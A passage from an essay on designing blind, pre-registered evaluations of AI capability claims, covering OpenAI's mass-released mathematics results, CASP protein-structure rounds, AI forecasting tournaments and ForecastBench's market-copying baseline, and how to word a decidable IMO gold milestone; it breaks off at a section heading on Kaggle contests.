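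*The Leaderboard Illusion* recommends that LMArena publish every score permanently and cap private variants, perhaps at three per provider at a time. LMArena offered only to mark the winning model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in after release, and only if the provider had tested more than ten models in parallel. This addresses the luck in picking the highest of many scores, but leaves the other scores hidden.

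### Ten results, then 372 out of 4,000

Research mathematics has no leaderboard, so a developer can choose which results to announce from a much larger pool of attempts. Tao (2026) wrote in January that individuals and company research groups have little reason to report that they tried an AI tool on an open problem and got nowhere, and that such reports are less likely to spread than news of a success. He praised two researchers, Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven, for recording both failures and successes on the open questions left by Paul Erdős. The success rate in their records was only one or two per cent. With more than 600 of these questions open, that still meant a respectable number of solutions, mostly to the easier ones. AI systems have improved enormously since then, but the incentive Tao described is the same.

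OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented what the company called a selection of ten results, on problems that had seen no progress for at least a decade. OpenAI put the cost of each result at under $2,000, but Willison (2026) pointed out that it had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without finding a solution. That number matters even to a reader who accepts all ten proofs. If one attempt in eleven succeeded, and failures cost as much as successes, the cost per solution, including failed attempts, was closer to $22,000.

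In late September a group of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton asked AI companies to supply this number. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) recommends that a company releasing many results at once should explain how it chose the problems, and how many others of comparable difficulty its models tried and failed to solve. (The group would prefer companies not to test advanced mathematics on private models at all.)

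OpenAI had been consulting the group, and a week later it largely followed this advice. On 6 October it posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* said that the release included statistics on the number of problems attempted, which TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) puts at about 4,000. OpenAI therefore reported solutions or progress on about 9% of the problems it tried. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) found that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27%. The claimed full solutions cover about 234 problems, or 6% of those tried.

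The next day OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated the argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. Leech and colleagues count 14 more that needed repairs, which they consider normal for work at the edge of mathematics. None of this changes the success rate much. Even if the three withdrawals meant three fewer solved problems, the rate would fall only from 9.3% to 9.2%.

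Knowing the total lets a reader make estimates that August's ten results did not allow. A mathematician with an open problem like those on OpenAI's list could estimate roughly a one-in-eleven chance of getting at least a partial answer. A reader can also see that the model failed far more often than it succeeded, which a list of 372 successes alone would not show. The total does not affect whether the proofs are valid. If OpenAI had left another 1,000 failures out of its count, the true rate would be about 7%, and the release would still be remarkable.

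But OpenAI gave its total after the work was done, so readers have to trust that it covers everything the company tried. Leech and colleagues note that the rate was well below the 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement. The later problems may have been harder, or the company may have counted attempts or successes differently. If OpenAI had deposited both lists of problems before starting, mathematicians could check whether the later ones were harder.

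An advance registration would also have settled what counted as success. Solving a special case can be a major advance or a minor one, and it is easier to be strict about this before seeing the answers. Registration would also have fixed the procedure. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. The exceptions include one of the most important results, a proof that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros in a region where nobody had been able to rule them out. Leech and colleagues infer that this proof took far more computing than the average result. It belongs in the collection but should not count towards the standard procedure's success rate.

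### Whether there is time to register

The obvious objection is that if a company had to negotiate a protocol for every test, as medical researchers do for a trial, its model would be out of date before anyone had agreed on the pass mark. OpenAI began training a new model on 28 August 2026. By 21 September, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the model had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and more than 100 other long-standing open problems.

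Filing a page of decisions takes an afternoon, though, and most of the decisions don't depend on the model, so someone can make them once and apply them to every new release. Epoch AI does something close to this. Its *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a set of open problems on which it tests leading systems around the time of their release, with four runs per problem and a limit of one million output tokens per run. Its *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes a list of 68 problems with public testing software and a default budget of $300 per problem, so the number of problems is already fixed for the next model, even if nobody has trained it yet.

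A standing protocol can make a system look worse than it is, because the developer may know a better way to prompt it or may be willing to spend more. For this reason, Epoch AI hopes to experiment with techniques from recent discoveries. FrontierMath Erdős also requires a system to write its proof in a form that a computer can check, so a system could solve a problem and still fail. A developer that thinks the standard harness is unfair can also register its own and publish both scores.

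Companies may also worry that a registration would reveal an unreleased model to competitors. They can avoid this by publishing only a cryptographic fingerprint of the document, as long as whoever holds the register counts how many predictions each company files. Otherwise a company could file ten predictions and reveal only the one that came true.

Nobody can register a discovery they didn't expect, and the model's progress surprised even OpenAI's own mathematicians. In medicine, researchers can report unexpected findings, but not as the result the trial was designed to test. They can then register a second trial to check them. OpenAI could do the same with its success rate. It could have outside mathematicians choose 400 new problems, then deposit the list and run the same model once on each problem. The average result in October took about three hours' worth of ChatGPT Pro computing, so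 the runs could probably be finished within days, although checking the proofs would take longer.

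## Finding questions that nobody can yet answer

Registration stops a developer from picking its questions after seeing the score, but it doesn't help if the answers are already in the training data. An organiser needs questions whose answers nobody can look up, but also needs the answers soon afterwards to mark the entries. Protein science provides a steady supply of such questions. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Laboratories can read the order of the amino acids (the sequence) fairly easily, but working out the shape can take years. A laboratory usually knows the shape for a while before publishing it, and CASP runs its tests during that time.

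### How a CASP round works

John Moult of the University of Maryland led the first round in 1994. The predictions for proteins with no known relatives were essentially random, according to *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021).

In CASP17, the 2026 round, laboratories could offer structures until 10 July. In its *Target Submission Instructions*, CASP asks them to keep each structure private for at least four weeks, with no preprints, abstracts or pictures on web pages before the prediction deadline. A laboratory ready to deposit its structure in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive, can mark it as a CASP target, and the archive then withholds it for eight weeks. CASP therefore often relies on people who already know a structure to keep it secret.

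CASP publishes the sequences on working days from late April to the end of July. Automatic servers have 72 hours to return a predicted structure, and other groups usually have two weeks. CASP allows each team up to five predictions per target, according to its *Questions and Answers*. According to *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*, two teams led the 2024 round when judged by their best predictions, but their lead shrank when the assessors looked only at each team's first choice, because the two were not especially good at picking their own best prediction.

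Many proteins work in clusters, and CASP17 tested predictions of these in two stages. Entrants first had to predict a cluster's shape and how many copies of each chain it contains. CASP then told them the number of copies and asked them to predict the shape again. A few days later, the MassiveFold team gave everyone a large set of candidate structures, which helps groups that cannot generate thousands of their own.

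The laboratories hand over their measured structures by September. Independent assessors compare them with the predictions, knowing each entrant only by a number. CASP bars assessors from competing in the category they judge, and entrants may not contact them directly. All the predictions and scores go online shortly before a conference, and papers in a scientific journal follow. Entrants who do not describe their method in an abstract get no recognition from the assessors and do not give a talk at the conference.

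### Why programs and people enter separately

A team that wants to enter both a program and its own experts must register two groups under two names. CASP's *Registration Instructions* define a server as a machine that receives the sequence directly from CASP's computer and returns a structure without human intervention. A regular group may combine software and human knowledge however it likes. Partway through the 2026 season, CASP (2026) counted 74 servers and 195 expert groups.

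AI announcements would be easier to interpret if they used the same label to separate automated results from those that may involve human help. A server's score reflects its software, so anyone with the software can expect similar results. A regular group's score also reflects the people in it, and an outsider can't tell how much they contributed. People could still help a server because it runs on the entrants' own computers, but the automatic exchange and short deadline make this difficult.

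One target from the 2020 round shows what the label is for. Of the 20 groups that did best on it, 12 submitted essentially the same structure. It came from tFold, a public server run by the Chinese company Tencent, and the other 11 groups had submitted tFold's output as their best answer, some with minor changes. Without a separate entry for the server, those 11 results would look like successes for human expertise.

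RNA-Puzzles, a similar blind test for RNA molecules, gives servers 48 hours and human experts three to four weeks, but ranks both on one scoreboard. Miao and Westhof say in *RNA-Puzzles in the AI era* that this makes the ranking hard to explain, and they want separate classes for human, server, hybrid and assisted predictions.

Because CASP has kept the classes separate, its results also show how the value of human help has changed. Groups with human input beat the servers for much of CASP's history. But in 2024 the best overall results on single proteins came from a server, and *AlphaFold3 at CASP16* reports that manual work did not significantly improve on the automatic predictions of DeepMind's AlphaFold 3.

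CASP also limits how many times a team can enter, usually to one regular group and one server. A team that wants more entries must explain in advance how the methods differ, and the organisers can disqualify the extras if they find no real difference. Under this rule, Meta would have had to explain how the 27 private variants it tested on Chatbot Arena differed from one another.

### How CASP scores a shape

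Software scores a prediction by laying it over the measured structure and checking how far each amino acid is from its true position. The global distance test (GDT) score is the average of the percentages of amino acids within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. An ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre, a little less than the width of an atom.

Suppose a prediction for a protein of ten amino acids has errors of 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 1.3, 1.8, 2.5, 3.6, 6 and 11 ångströms. Four of the ten are within 1 ångström, six within 2, eight within 4 and nine within 8. The GDT score is the average of these percentages, (40 + 60 + 80 + 90) / 4 = 67.5. If the last amino acid were 30 ångströms out instead of 11, the score would still be 67.5, but the root-mean-square error, a more familiar measure, would rise from 4.3 to 9.8. GDT therefore gives proper credit to a prediction that is mostly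 right but misplaces one end of the protein.

Very roughly, a score of 20 is random, 50 means the overall shape is right, and above 80 the details start to be right too. A score of 100 is almost impossible because the structure determined in the laboratory also has errors. The score at which a prediction is as good as an experiment is a matter of judgement. Moult informally put it at about 90, and Lupas and colleagues at 95.

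### AlphaFold 2 in 2020

CASP's best scores barely moved for more than a decade after its fifth round. Then DeepMind entered the first AlphaFold in 2018 and won, although it had the best prediction for only about a third of the targets. DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in the 2020 round, CASP14. *AlphaFold* (DeepMind, 2020) reports that the system's median score was 92.4 across all targets and 87.0 on the hardest ones, which had no detectable relative of known structure. The organisers' overview, *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021), reports that about two-thirds of the 96 scored proteins and parts of proteins had predictions above 90. Other groups beat AlphaFold 2 on only four of them.

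CASP ranks groups by z-scores, the number of standard deviations a result lies above the average entry for the same target. According to *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough*, AlphaFold 2's z-scores totaled 244.0 and the next group's totaled 92.1. AlphaFold 2 therefore averaged 2.65 standard deviations above the field, compared with 1.00 for the runner-up.

Results this good made the assessors suspicious. They knew the entrant only as group 427, and at an online meeting in August 2020 one of them, Nick Grishin, said the group was either "close to solving the folding problem or they cheated somehow". Lupas and colleagues, who were also assessors, could check by using a receptor from a microbe. Their laboratory had held X-ray data on it for almost a decade without being able to work out its structure. X-rays scattered by a crystal leave a pattern that records how strong each wave is but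 not its phase, meaning where its peaks fall, and nobody can compute the structure without the phases. A guess at the structure can supply them, but usually only if it is accurate enough.

The receptor became a CASP target. AlphaFold 2's prediction scored around 80, and the laboratory easily solved the structure with it. The next best groups' predictions scored around 55, with the right overall shape but too many local errors to be much use. Nobody could have leaked the structure because nobody had solved it yet. This doesn't rule out leaks on other targets, but a group would have needed inside help from many separate laboratories to cheat its way to such good results across the whole set, and it would still have had to predict this structure without a leak.

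The organisers also checked whether apparent errors by AlphaFold 2 were really errors in the answer key. An assessor examined 105 amino acids from seven targets, all in small regions where the best predictions differed from experiment. Of these, 64 were close to points where neighbouring molecules touch in the crystal. The crystal had probably bent them, so the prediction may have been nearer to the protein's shape in a living cell. In another case, the best predictions fitted the laboratory's raw measurements better than the laboratory's structure did.

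Outsiders accepted the result at once, largely because they did not have to rely on DeepMind's own account. CASP announced it in its own press release, *Artificial intelligence solution to a 50-year-old science challenge could 'revolutionise' medical research* (2020), reporting that about two-thirds of the predictions were comparable to laboratory work and noting that the targets were single proteins, not complexes. In the same release, Janet Thornton, a leading structural biologist with no ties to CASP or DeepMind, welcomed it as the solution to one of biology's biggest mysteries. The test had also been running for 26 years, and the results of most earlier rounds had been disappointing. At the 2025 mathematics olympiad, by contrast, the companies announced their results first, and the organisers would confirm only that the proofs were correct.

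DeepMind did not enter AlphaFold 2 in CASP14 as a server, so the rules allowed its staff to help, and the result did not show what the program could do alone. Later tests settled most of that doubt. *AlphaFold two years on* describes a study of 215 recent structures whose phases laboratories had determined by experiment, probably because guesses at the structure had failed. AlphaFold predictions were good enough guesses for 208 of them. In 2024, a public server running AlphaFold 2 had the same median score on single proteins as the AlphaFold 3 server, though with more bad failures.

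### Two kinds of plateau

At CASP16 in 2024, scores stopped rising in several categories, but not always for the same reason. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* found that, for every individual protein, at least one entrant had identified the overall fold. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, attribute the lack of further progress on individual proteins to the limits of the laboratory data. Better programs would not score much higher, because the data used to judge predictions aren't accurate enough to distinguish between them.

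In other areas, the methods themselves had stopped improving. Even the leading groups predicted only slightly more than half of the protein complexes to high accuracy. Almost every RNA prediction was poor unless a related structure was available. When entrants ranked drug-like molecules by how tightly they bind to a protein, the agreement with experiment was only 0.42, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relation. Giving entrants the measured structures of the protein-molecule complexes did not help.

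CASP responded by changing the questions. Its 2026 call for targets gave laboratories a rule of thumb that a structure AlphaFold 3 can already predict well probably isn't hard enough. The mathematics olympiad may have to do something similar to learn more about AI systems that score 42 out of 42. But a test made of questions that one program fails will understate that program's ability, and probably that of the many others built on it. Scores also become harder to compare between rounds. Even before this change, *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* noted that a newly solved structure chosen at random would be easier to predict than most CASP targets, so a CASP score doesn't estimate how well a program will do in everyday laboratory use.

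On 30 November 2026, the day the CASP17 conference opened in Rome, the Chinese news agency Xinhua reported that a joint team from Nankai University and the national supercomputing centre in Tianjin had won several first places (*我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, 毛 and 杨, 2026). The team came first in categories including single proteins, complexes overall, and immune complexes (such as an antibody bound to its target), where earlier methods had often failed. Its system runs several prediction programs in parallel and then chooses among the results. The news came from the Tianjin centre, and the story gives ranks without scores. A team can come first in a category where everyone did badly, so the ranks don't show whether anyone has got past the plateau.

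### A small, slow supply

Laboratories supplied about 1,300 targets over CASP's first sixteen rounds, or roughly 80 a round. That is enough to detect a gap as large as AlphaFold 2's, but individual categories contain few targets. CASP16 had eight complexes of antibodies, or their smaller relatives called nanobodies, with the molecules they bind. One group's approach was impressive but scored poorly on three of the eight. If the other five count as successes, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 24% to 91%.

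Adding questions does not always add independent evidence. In 2024 the drug company Roche contributed 189 complexes in which different small molecules bind to the same protein, autotaxin. A method that happens to suit autotaxin will do well on most of them.

CASP also has little control over which targets it receives. A laboratory that contributes must delay its own publication and hand over its data, and its main reward is an invitation to co-author a paper. In 2024, 56 research groups from 15 countries contributed. The organisers had hoped that year for a larger set of molecules that switch between several shapes, but they only partly succeeded. In 2020, the pandemic closed so many laboratories that CASP had to drop one category. Its new focus on difficult structures makes good targets even harder to find.

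CASP holds a round every two years, which is slow by the standards of AI. AlphaFold 3 came out in the middle of CASP16, and a developer who makes a claim just after one round may wait nearly two years for the next. Kaggle contests on RNA have filled part of the gap. CASP can also test a public system without its developer taking part. In 2024, a research group unconnected with DeepMind used AlphaFold 3's website to make predictions and entered them. The organisers also ran AlphaFold 3 as a comparison in the category for small molecules, where it beat every entrant at predicting how the molecules fit into the protein.

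### Close relatives in the training data

Even when an answer is secret, the training data may contain similar ones. Proteins with a common ancestor usually have much the same shape, even when their sequences have become very different. AlphaFold 2 had trained on about 170,000 public structures, so a high score might mean that it had worked out a new shape or that it had adapted the known shape of a related protein. The difference is important for a claim about what the program can do, though a biologist who just needs the shape may not care.

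CASP therefore sorts its targets by how closely they resemble structures already in the archive. In 2020 the best predictions scored about 95 at the easy end of the range and about 85 at the hard end, a much smaller drop than in earlier rounds. Some of the remaining drop may have come from the laboratory data, which tended to be least precise for the hardest targets. So AlphaFold 2 depended only slightly on having a similar known structure to work from.

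For RNA, by contrast, the same comparison in 2024 showed that success depended almost entirely on having a related structure. An average over all the targets would not have shown this. The results for small molecules are harder to interpret because most of the proteins were well-known drug targets, and the archive already held fragments resembling many of the compounds. Only one target in the set came from a search for new classes of compound. Kryshtafovych and colleagues cite a separate study in which this type of method did far worse on novel complexes.

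General-purpose AI systems can also look things up during the test. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how well coding agents, which write and run their own programs, could predict protein structures. The agents did reasonably well when they could search databases of sequences and structures, but their accuracy dropped sharply without that access. Both results are useful, as long as the announcement makes clear which one it reports.

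Miao and Westhof want organisers to check for leakage before they release a target and again after the round, and to put targets with known relatives in a separate category from those without. A mathematics contest could do the same by rating how closely each new problem resembles older ones and reporting scores for the familiar and unfamiliar problems separately. This would take more judgement than comparing proteins, because software can compare two sequences, while two mathematics problems can share an idea without sharing any words.

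### Where else to find unpublished answers

The supply of questions depends on people who would be finding the answers anyway and are willing to keep them secret for a month. Neighbouring parts of biology have such people. RNA-Puzzles has used unpublished RNA structures for more than a decade, and a related contest called CAPRI does the same for protein complexes. Drug companies hold large private collections of measurements and can release them after a contest, as Roche did. Research mathematicians also prove results some time before they post them, so they could offer questions on the same terms, although a proof may be harder to keep secret because, unlike a crystal, it can be emailed.

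Where an experiment is cheap enough, organisers can produce the answers by testing the entries. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and the laboratory company Adaptyv ran a contest in which people used AI to design proteins for five medical challenges. Adaptyv promised to make and test more than 5,000 of the designs, with over $1 million of support for the laboratory work, or on the order of $200 per design. Nobody can leak the answer in such a contest, because it does not exist until somebody makes and tests the protein.

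The same approach can expose a weakness that doesn't show in the headline figures. *AI蛋白質設計大突破 高通量實驗推動藥物研發閉環* (康, 2026) reports that 70% of the designs submitted to AIntibody, a blinded antibody design contest, bound to their target. But in the part of the contest where computers had to rank sequences without laboratory data, they did worse than random choice.

The olympiads instead write new problems. The people who set them know the answers and must keep them secret, so they have to be trustworthy as well as inventive. Forecasting contests need no secrets because they ask about events that have not happened yet.

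Many of the abilities that AI developers announce have no such supply of questions with answers soon to be published. Nobody is due to publish the right way to run a long software project or advise a company on a merger, and two good answers may look very different. An organiser can write new tasks and keep them private, but still has to get people to agree on what a good answer would be.

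## Using future events as the answer key

A forecasting tournament is blind as long as the site records the time of each forecast and closes the question before anyone knows the outcome. The main risk is that some forecasters have inside knowledge. In late March a Tesla manager may already know roughly how many cars the company has delivered that quarter, so a question about the total should close before then.

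### Scoring a probability

A single outcome can't show whether a 70% forecast was right, so organisers score many forecasts together. The Brier score is the average squared difference between each probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better.

| Forecast | What happened | Squared error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | The event occurred | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 |
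| 70% | It did not occur | (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 |
| 20% | It did not occur | (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 |

The average is 0.54 / 3 = 0.18. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters get their best (lowest) expected score by reporting what they really believe. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability *q* but reports *p*. The expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which simplifies to (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. If the forecaster believes the probability is 70%, the expected score is 0.21 for reporting 70%, 0.25 for reporting 50%, and 0.30 for reporting 100%. If the score used absolute instead of squared error, reporting 100% would beat reporting 70%, with an expected score of 0.30 instead of 0.42.

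A prize for first place can again tempt entrants to exaggerate, because someone who has to beat a hundred others may do better with extreme forecasts, which usually lose but occasionally win by a lot. Asking many questions weakens this incentive because luck tends to average out.

### Entering a bot and drawing the questions

Metaculus runs its main bot tournament three times a year. Makers register a bot account, and Metaculus' *AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* allows each user only one bot that can win prizes. The 2024 rules ban human involvement, but a bot may use anything generally available to human forecasters, including public forecasts on other sites. Each forecast must include a comment explaining its reasoning, and Metaculus publishes these comments after the question closes.

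Each season has 300 to 500 questions, according to Metaculus. Staff write some for the contest and take others from the main site. A smaller contest, MiniBench, has about 60 questions every two weeks, and software writes and settles them. Metaculus expects MiniBench to be somewhat noisier.

The spring 2026 comparison between bots and professional forecasters used 99 of the 297 questions in the bots' own tournament. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots and chose the bot team based on performance on the other questions. If it had picked the bots that did best on the shared 99, luck would have inflated the team's score.

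ForecastBench, run by the non-profit Forecasting Research Institute, draws most of its questions automatically. The paper that introduced it, *ForecastBench* (2024), describes a regularly updated set of 1,000 questions, but each round now has 500. Half come from prediction markets, where people trade on the outcome of events and the price serves as a probability. Software generates the other half from databases on subjects such as share prices, economic statistics and armed conflicts. Entrants may use search tools, extra training or several models at once, and some appear on the leaderboard anonymously.

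### Results in 2026

In the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus's bot team finished 20.03 points behind the professionals on 93 questions (95% confidence interval: 11.41 to 28.63). By spring 2026, the gap was 1.25 points on 99 questions. The professionals did better on 64% of those 99, but the bots nearly made up the difference with larger wins on the rest. The confidence intervals for the two gaps do not overlap, so the bots had almost certainly improved. It is less clear whether they had caught up, because a different set of questions could easily have produced a wider gap or a win for the bots.

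How an AI compares with the public depends heavily on which people are counted. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's own bots ranked 33rd against 1,130 humans in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a contest mainly for people. That puts it in the top 3%, but it also ranked 33rd against the 54 people who had forecast on most of the questions, which is below the middle. Some of the humans may have had AI help, since Metaculus lets people use AI tools in its ordinary contests if the final forecasts reflect their own decisions.

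ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The paper *ForecastBench* reports that expert forecasters clearly beat the best language model on a sample of 200 questions in 2024 (*p* < 0.001). Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* later extrapolated the trend and projected parity in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027. The institute's announcement, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, followed in July 2026. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

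The evidence for parity is a set of *p*-values: 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. The data could not show a difference in accuracy, but a test with too few questions would also fail to detect a real difference. The institute acknowledges that the intervals overlap substantially and that the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

The human forecasts in the comparison are also old. They come from 39 superforecasters who made one set of forecasts in July 2024, and only 57 of their market questions had a settled answer by August 2026. The latest models answered entirely different questions, so the institute has to adjust for differences in difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that AI systems keep improving while the human baseline stays the same. Good Judgment sells superforecasting, but the objection is sound, and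 the institute's own post makes much the same point. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

### How a forecasting score can mislead

Entrants can do fairly well on ForecastBench's market questions without forecasting anything, because they see each market's price from ten days before their forecasts are due and can submit it as their answer. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis with published code, calculates what this would score on the benchmark's index, where higher is better and answering 50% to everything scores about 50. Copying the price would score 70.9, while the superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi scored 76.6. Three-quarters of the entries on the leaderboard did no better than copying. ForecastBench's own baseline models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, which is still lower than copying would score.

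Dominus also tested 527 entries against the market one by one. Of these, 442 did significantly worse, and none did demonstrably better after a correction for running so many tests. The post describes a comparison with the price that entrants saw, but the scoring uses the more accurate price on the due date, so the test was a little harsh. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest, with uncorrected *p*-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus argues that the correction should not apply to these two because other people had singled them out weeks earlier. This is a fair use of pre-registration logic, although those people had already seen the leaderboard when they made their choice.

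Using market prices is fair, and the superforecasters saw them too. A company that wants good forecasts should want its system to look at the market. But to show that the system has judgement of its own, the company should report how much more accurate it is than the market price. Metaculus's original design made it harder for bots to copy the crowd by hiding its forecast while a question was open, according to *Announcing the AI Forecasting Benchmark Series*, though a bot could still look up similar questions elsewhere.

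Correlated questions make a tournament look larger than it is. A war, for example, can upset forecasts about oil, inflation, share prices and an election at once. If the errors on any two questions have a correlation of only 0.05, the average over *n* questions is as reliable as one over *n* / (1 + 0.05(*n* − 1)) independent questions, so 100 questions are about as informative as 17 independent ones. ForecastBench collects up to eight forecasts on each database question, and a surprise that ruins one will often ruin the others. Metaculus's interval for its 99 questions comes from a standard formula that treats them as independent. The questions covered many subjects, which limits the correlation, but an interval that accounted for it would probably be somewhat wider.

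Scores based on few resolved questions are unreliable even when the questions are uncorrelated. In Metaculus's spring tournament, two bots had average scores good enough for the top five but had answered only 51 and 137 of the 297 questions. Metaculus ranks bots by total score, so they finished 41st and 21st. This keeps bots from ranking high through luck on a few questions, but a bot can also rank low because it started late.

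Some researchers avoid the wait with a backtest, which asks a system about past events as if they hadn't happened yet. The outcome can leak in if the model trained on later text, or if its search tool finds an article updated after the event. A system can also match the market in a backtest by copying the market's forecasts. Dominus recounts that in July 2026 the Financial Times found an AI system did as well as the market at predicting US Federal Reserve rate decisions. Copying is a more likely explanation than a leak, because the system reportedly relied on market trackers and a leak should have put it ahead of the market.

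Finally, a question's wording may not settle whether the event happened. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* discusses a market on whether Iran's supreme leader would be out of power, which counted him as out if something prevented him from fulfilling his duties. Taken literally, that could include being stuck in a lift for half an hour. Prediction sites settle thousands of markets a month, so some will involve ambiguities like this.

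### One gold medal, several verdicts

Forecasters spent years predicting when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and a 2022 tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters included the question. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* counts the milestone as achieved in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%. Those forecasts earn Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84, close to the worst possible score of 1.

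Other people who asked about the same milestone reached different verdicts. Their questions included Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025), Polymarket's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* and Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021).

| Question | Required, besides a gold-level result | Status after July 2025 |
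| --- | --- | --- |
| Manifold, any AI | A system built before the exam, and one of two named people to acknowledge the success | Yes |
| Manifold, accessible AI | A system that some outsiders could already run | No |
| Polymarket | A win according to the IMO Grand Challenge or the AIMO Prize | "No" shares at 99.9 cents in the last trades |
| Metaculus | An open-source system | Still open |

The first of these grew out of a disagreement between two AI researchers. Paul Christiano put the chance of a gold by 2025 below 8%, and Eliezer Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Before the 2025 results came out, Christiano posted detailed terms. The AI had to solve enough problems within the students' four and a half hours a day, with no partial credit. It could write many proofs but had to choose one to submit. He would accept a company's own marking if it looked defensible. The result OpenAI announced met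 these terms, if the company's account was accurate, and Christiano conceded.

The title and first sentence of Polymarket's market were about whether any AI would win a gold medal, but the rule then named two outside projects as the source of the answer. One of them, the IMO Grand Challenge, required a system to receive the problems and write its proofs in Lean, and to be open-source and public before the first day of the exam. OpenAI's and DeepMind's systems met neither requirement. The Grand Challenge described its rules as "only a preliminary proposal", and one participant in *gdm claims gold medal* (Thaman, 2025), a thread on the project's forum, called the project "sort of dead". About $1 million of trading therefore depended on unfinished rules that perhaps nobody was administering.

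In the same thread, another participant suggested that the committee might relax the conditions now that the IMO had confirmed DeepMind's solutions. Kunvar Thaman replied that "you cannot waive off the pre-agreed upon criteria post-hoc". Kevin Buzzard said the challenge had always been meant to promote proof software and open-source methods. If so, "No" was the right answer to the Grand Challenge's question, but it was a mistake to use that answer to settle a different question.

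Polymarket repeated the rule for 2026 in its market *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026*, where "Yes" shares traded at 82 cents in June. By August, after two companies had announced perfect scores at the Shanghai olympiad, the price had fallen to around 15 to 22 cents. Only about $10,000 had changed hands, so the price is weak evidence, but traders may have started to read the rule. If the 2022 tournament had used this rule for 2025 and settled on "No", the superforecasters' 2.3% forecast would have earned a Brier score of 0.0005 instead of 0.95.

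### Writing a milestone that someone can decide

A decidable version of "an AI wins IMO gold" might read as follows.

> An AI system makes one attempt at all six problems of the 2027 IMO, within the students' time limits and without internet access or human help. Its developer has fixed the model and harness by 1 July. By 31 August, IMO-appointed markers give it a score at or above that year's gold cutoff. A named adjudicator settles disputes, and any condition without public evidence by 31 August counts as unmet.

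Fixing the harness before the exam, as well as the model, would have prevented a dispute in 2025. Soon after that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), researchers reported gold-level results from a model that the public could already use. In Manifold's *An AI model published prior to the 2025 IMO achieves gold medal*, traders disagreed about whether the result counted, because the researchers had built the harness after the exam and, according to one trader, had given small hints on two problems. The creator of the accessible-AI market ruled that it did not count, joking that he could also get all six problems right by putting the solutions in the prompt and asking the model to repeat them.

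Christiano's terms also barred a company from defining a hundred systems and announcing whichever won. If a company would not disclose its system's running time and the system seemed to need a lot of computing, he would assume it had exceeded the limit. That assumption puts the burden of proof on the developer, who alone can remove the doubt.

The deadline has to allow time for careful marking but not for contamination. One trader in a copy of the Manifold market called its end-of-year deadline "nuts", because solutions appear online within days and any model released in December could have trained on them. A stricter market quoted there allowed one month. The same trader noticed that the main market needed only one of the two men to acknowledge success, which biased it towards "Yes". *I bet USD500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes a better way to settle the outcome. The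 two sides dropped the open-source condition and agreed beforehand that Zvi Mowshowitz would decide if they could not.

More detail doesn't always improve a definition. The Grand Challenge used Lean to remove ambiguity about marking, but systems then reached the gold standard in ordinary English. A sentence about the question's purpose helps an adjudicator with cases that nobody foresaw. The creator of the accessible-AI market had explained that he wanted to minimise the information that could flow from the exam to the model, so the hints were easy to rule on.

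The hardest condition to check is that the developer did not change the system after seeing the problems. Christiano planned to ask the company, and to give it the benefit of the doubt if it had attempted the problems within a week of the exam.

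## Sealing the test and the entry

The surest way to stop developers from changing a system after seeing the questions is to collect the system first. In many Kaggle contests, entrants submit a program, and Kaggle runs it on questions they have never seen. The companies with the strongest models won't hand over copies of them, so testing those models requires more trust from the company, the tester, or both.

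### How a Kaggle contest works

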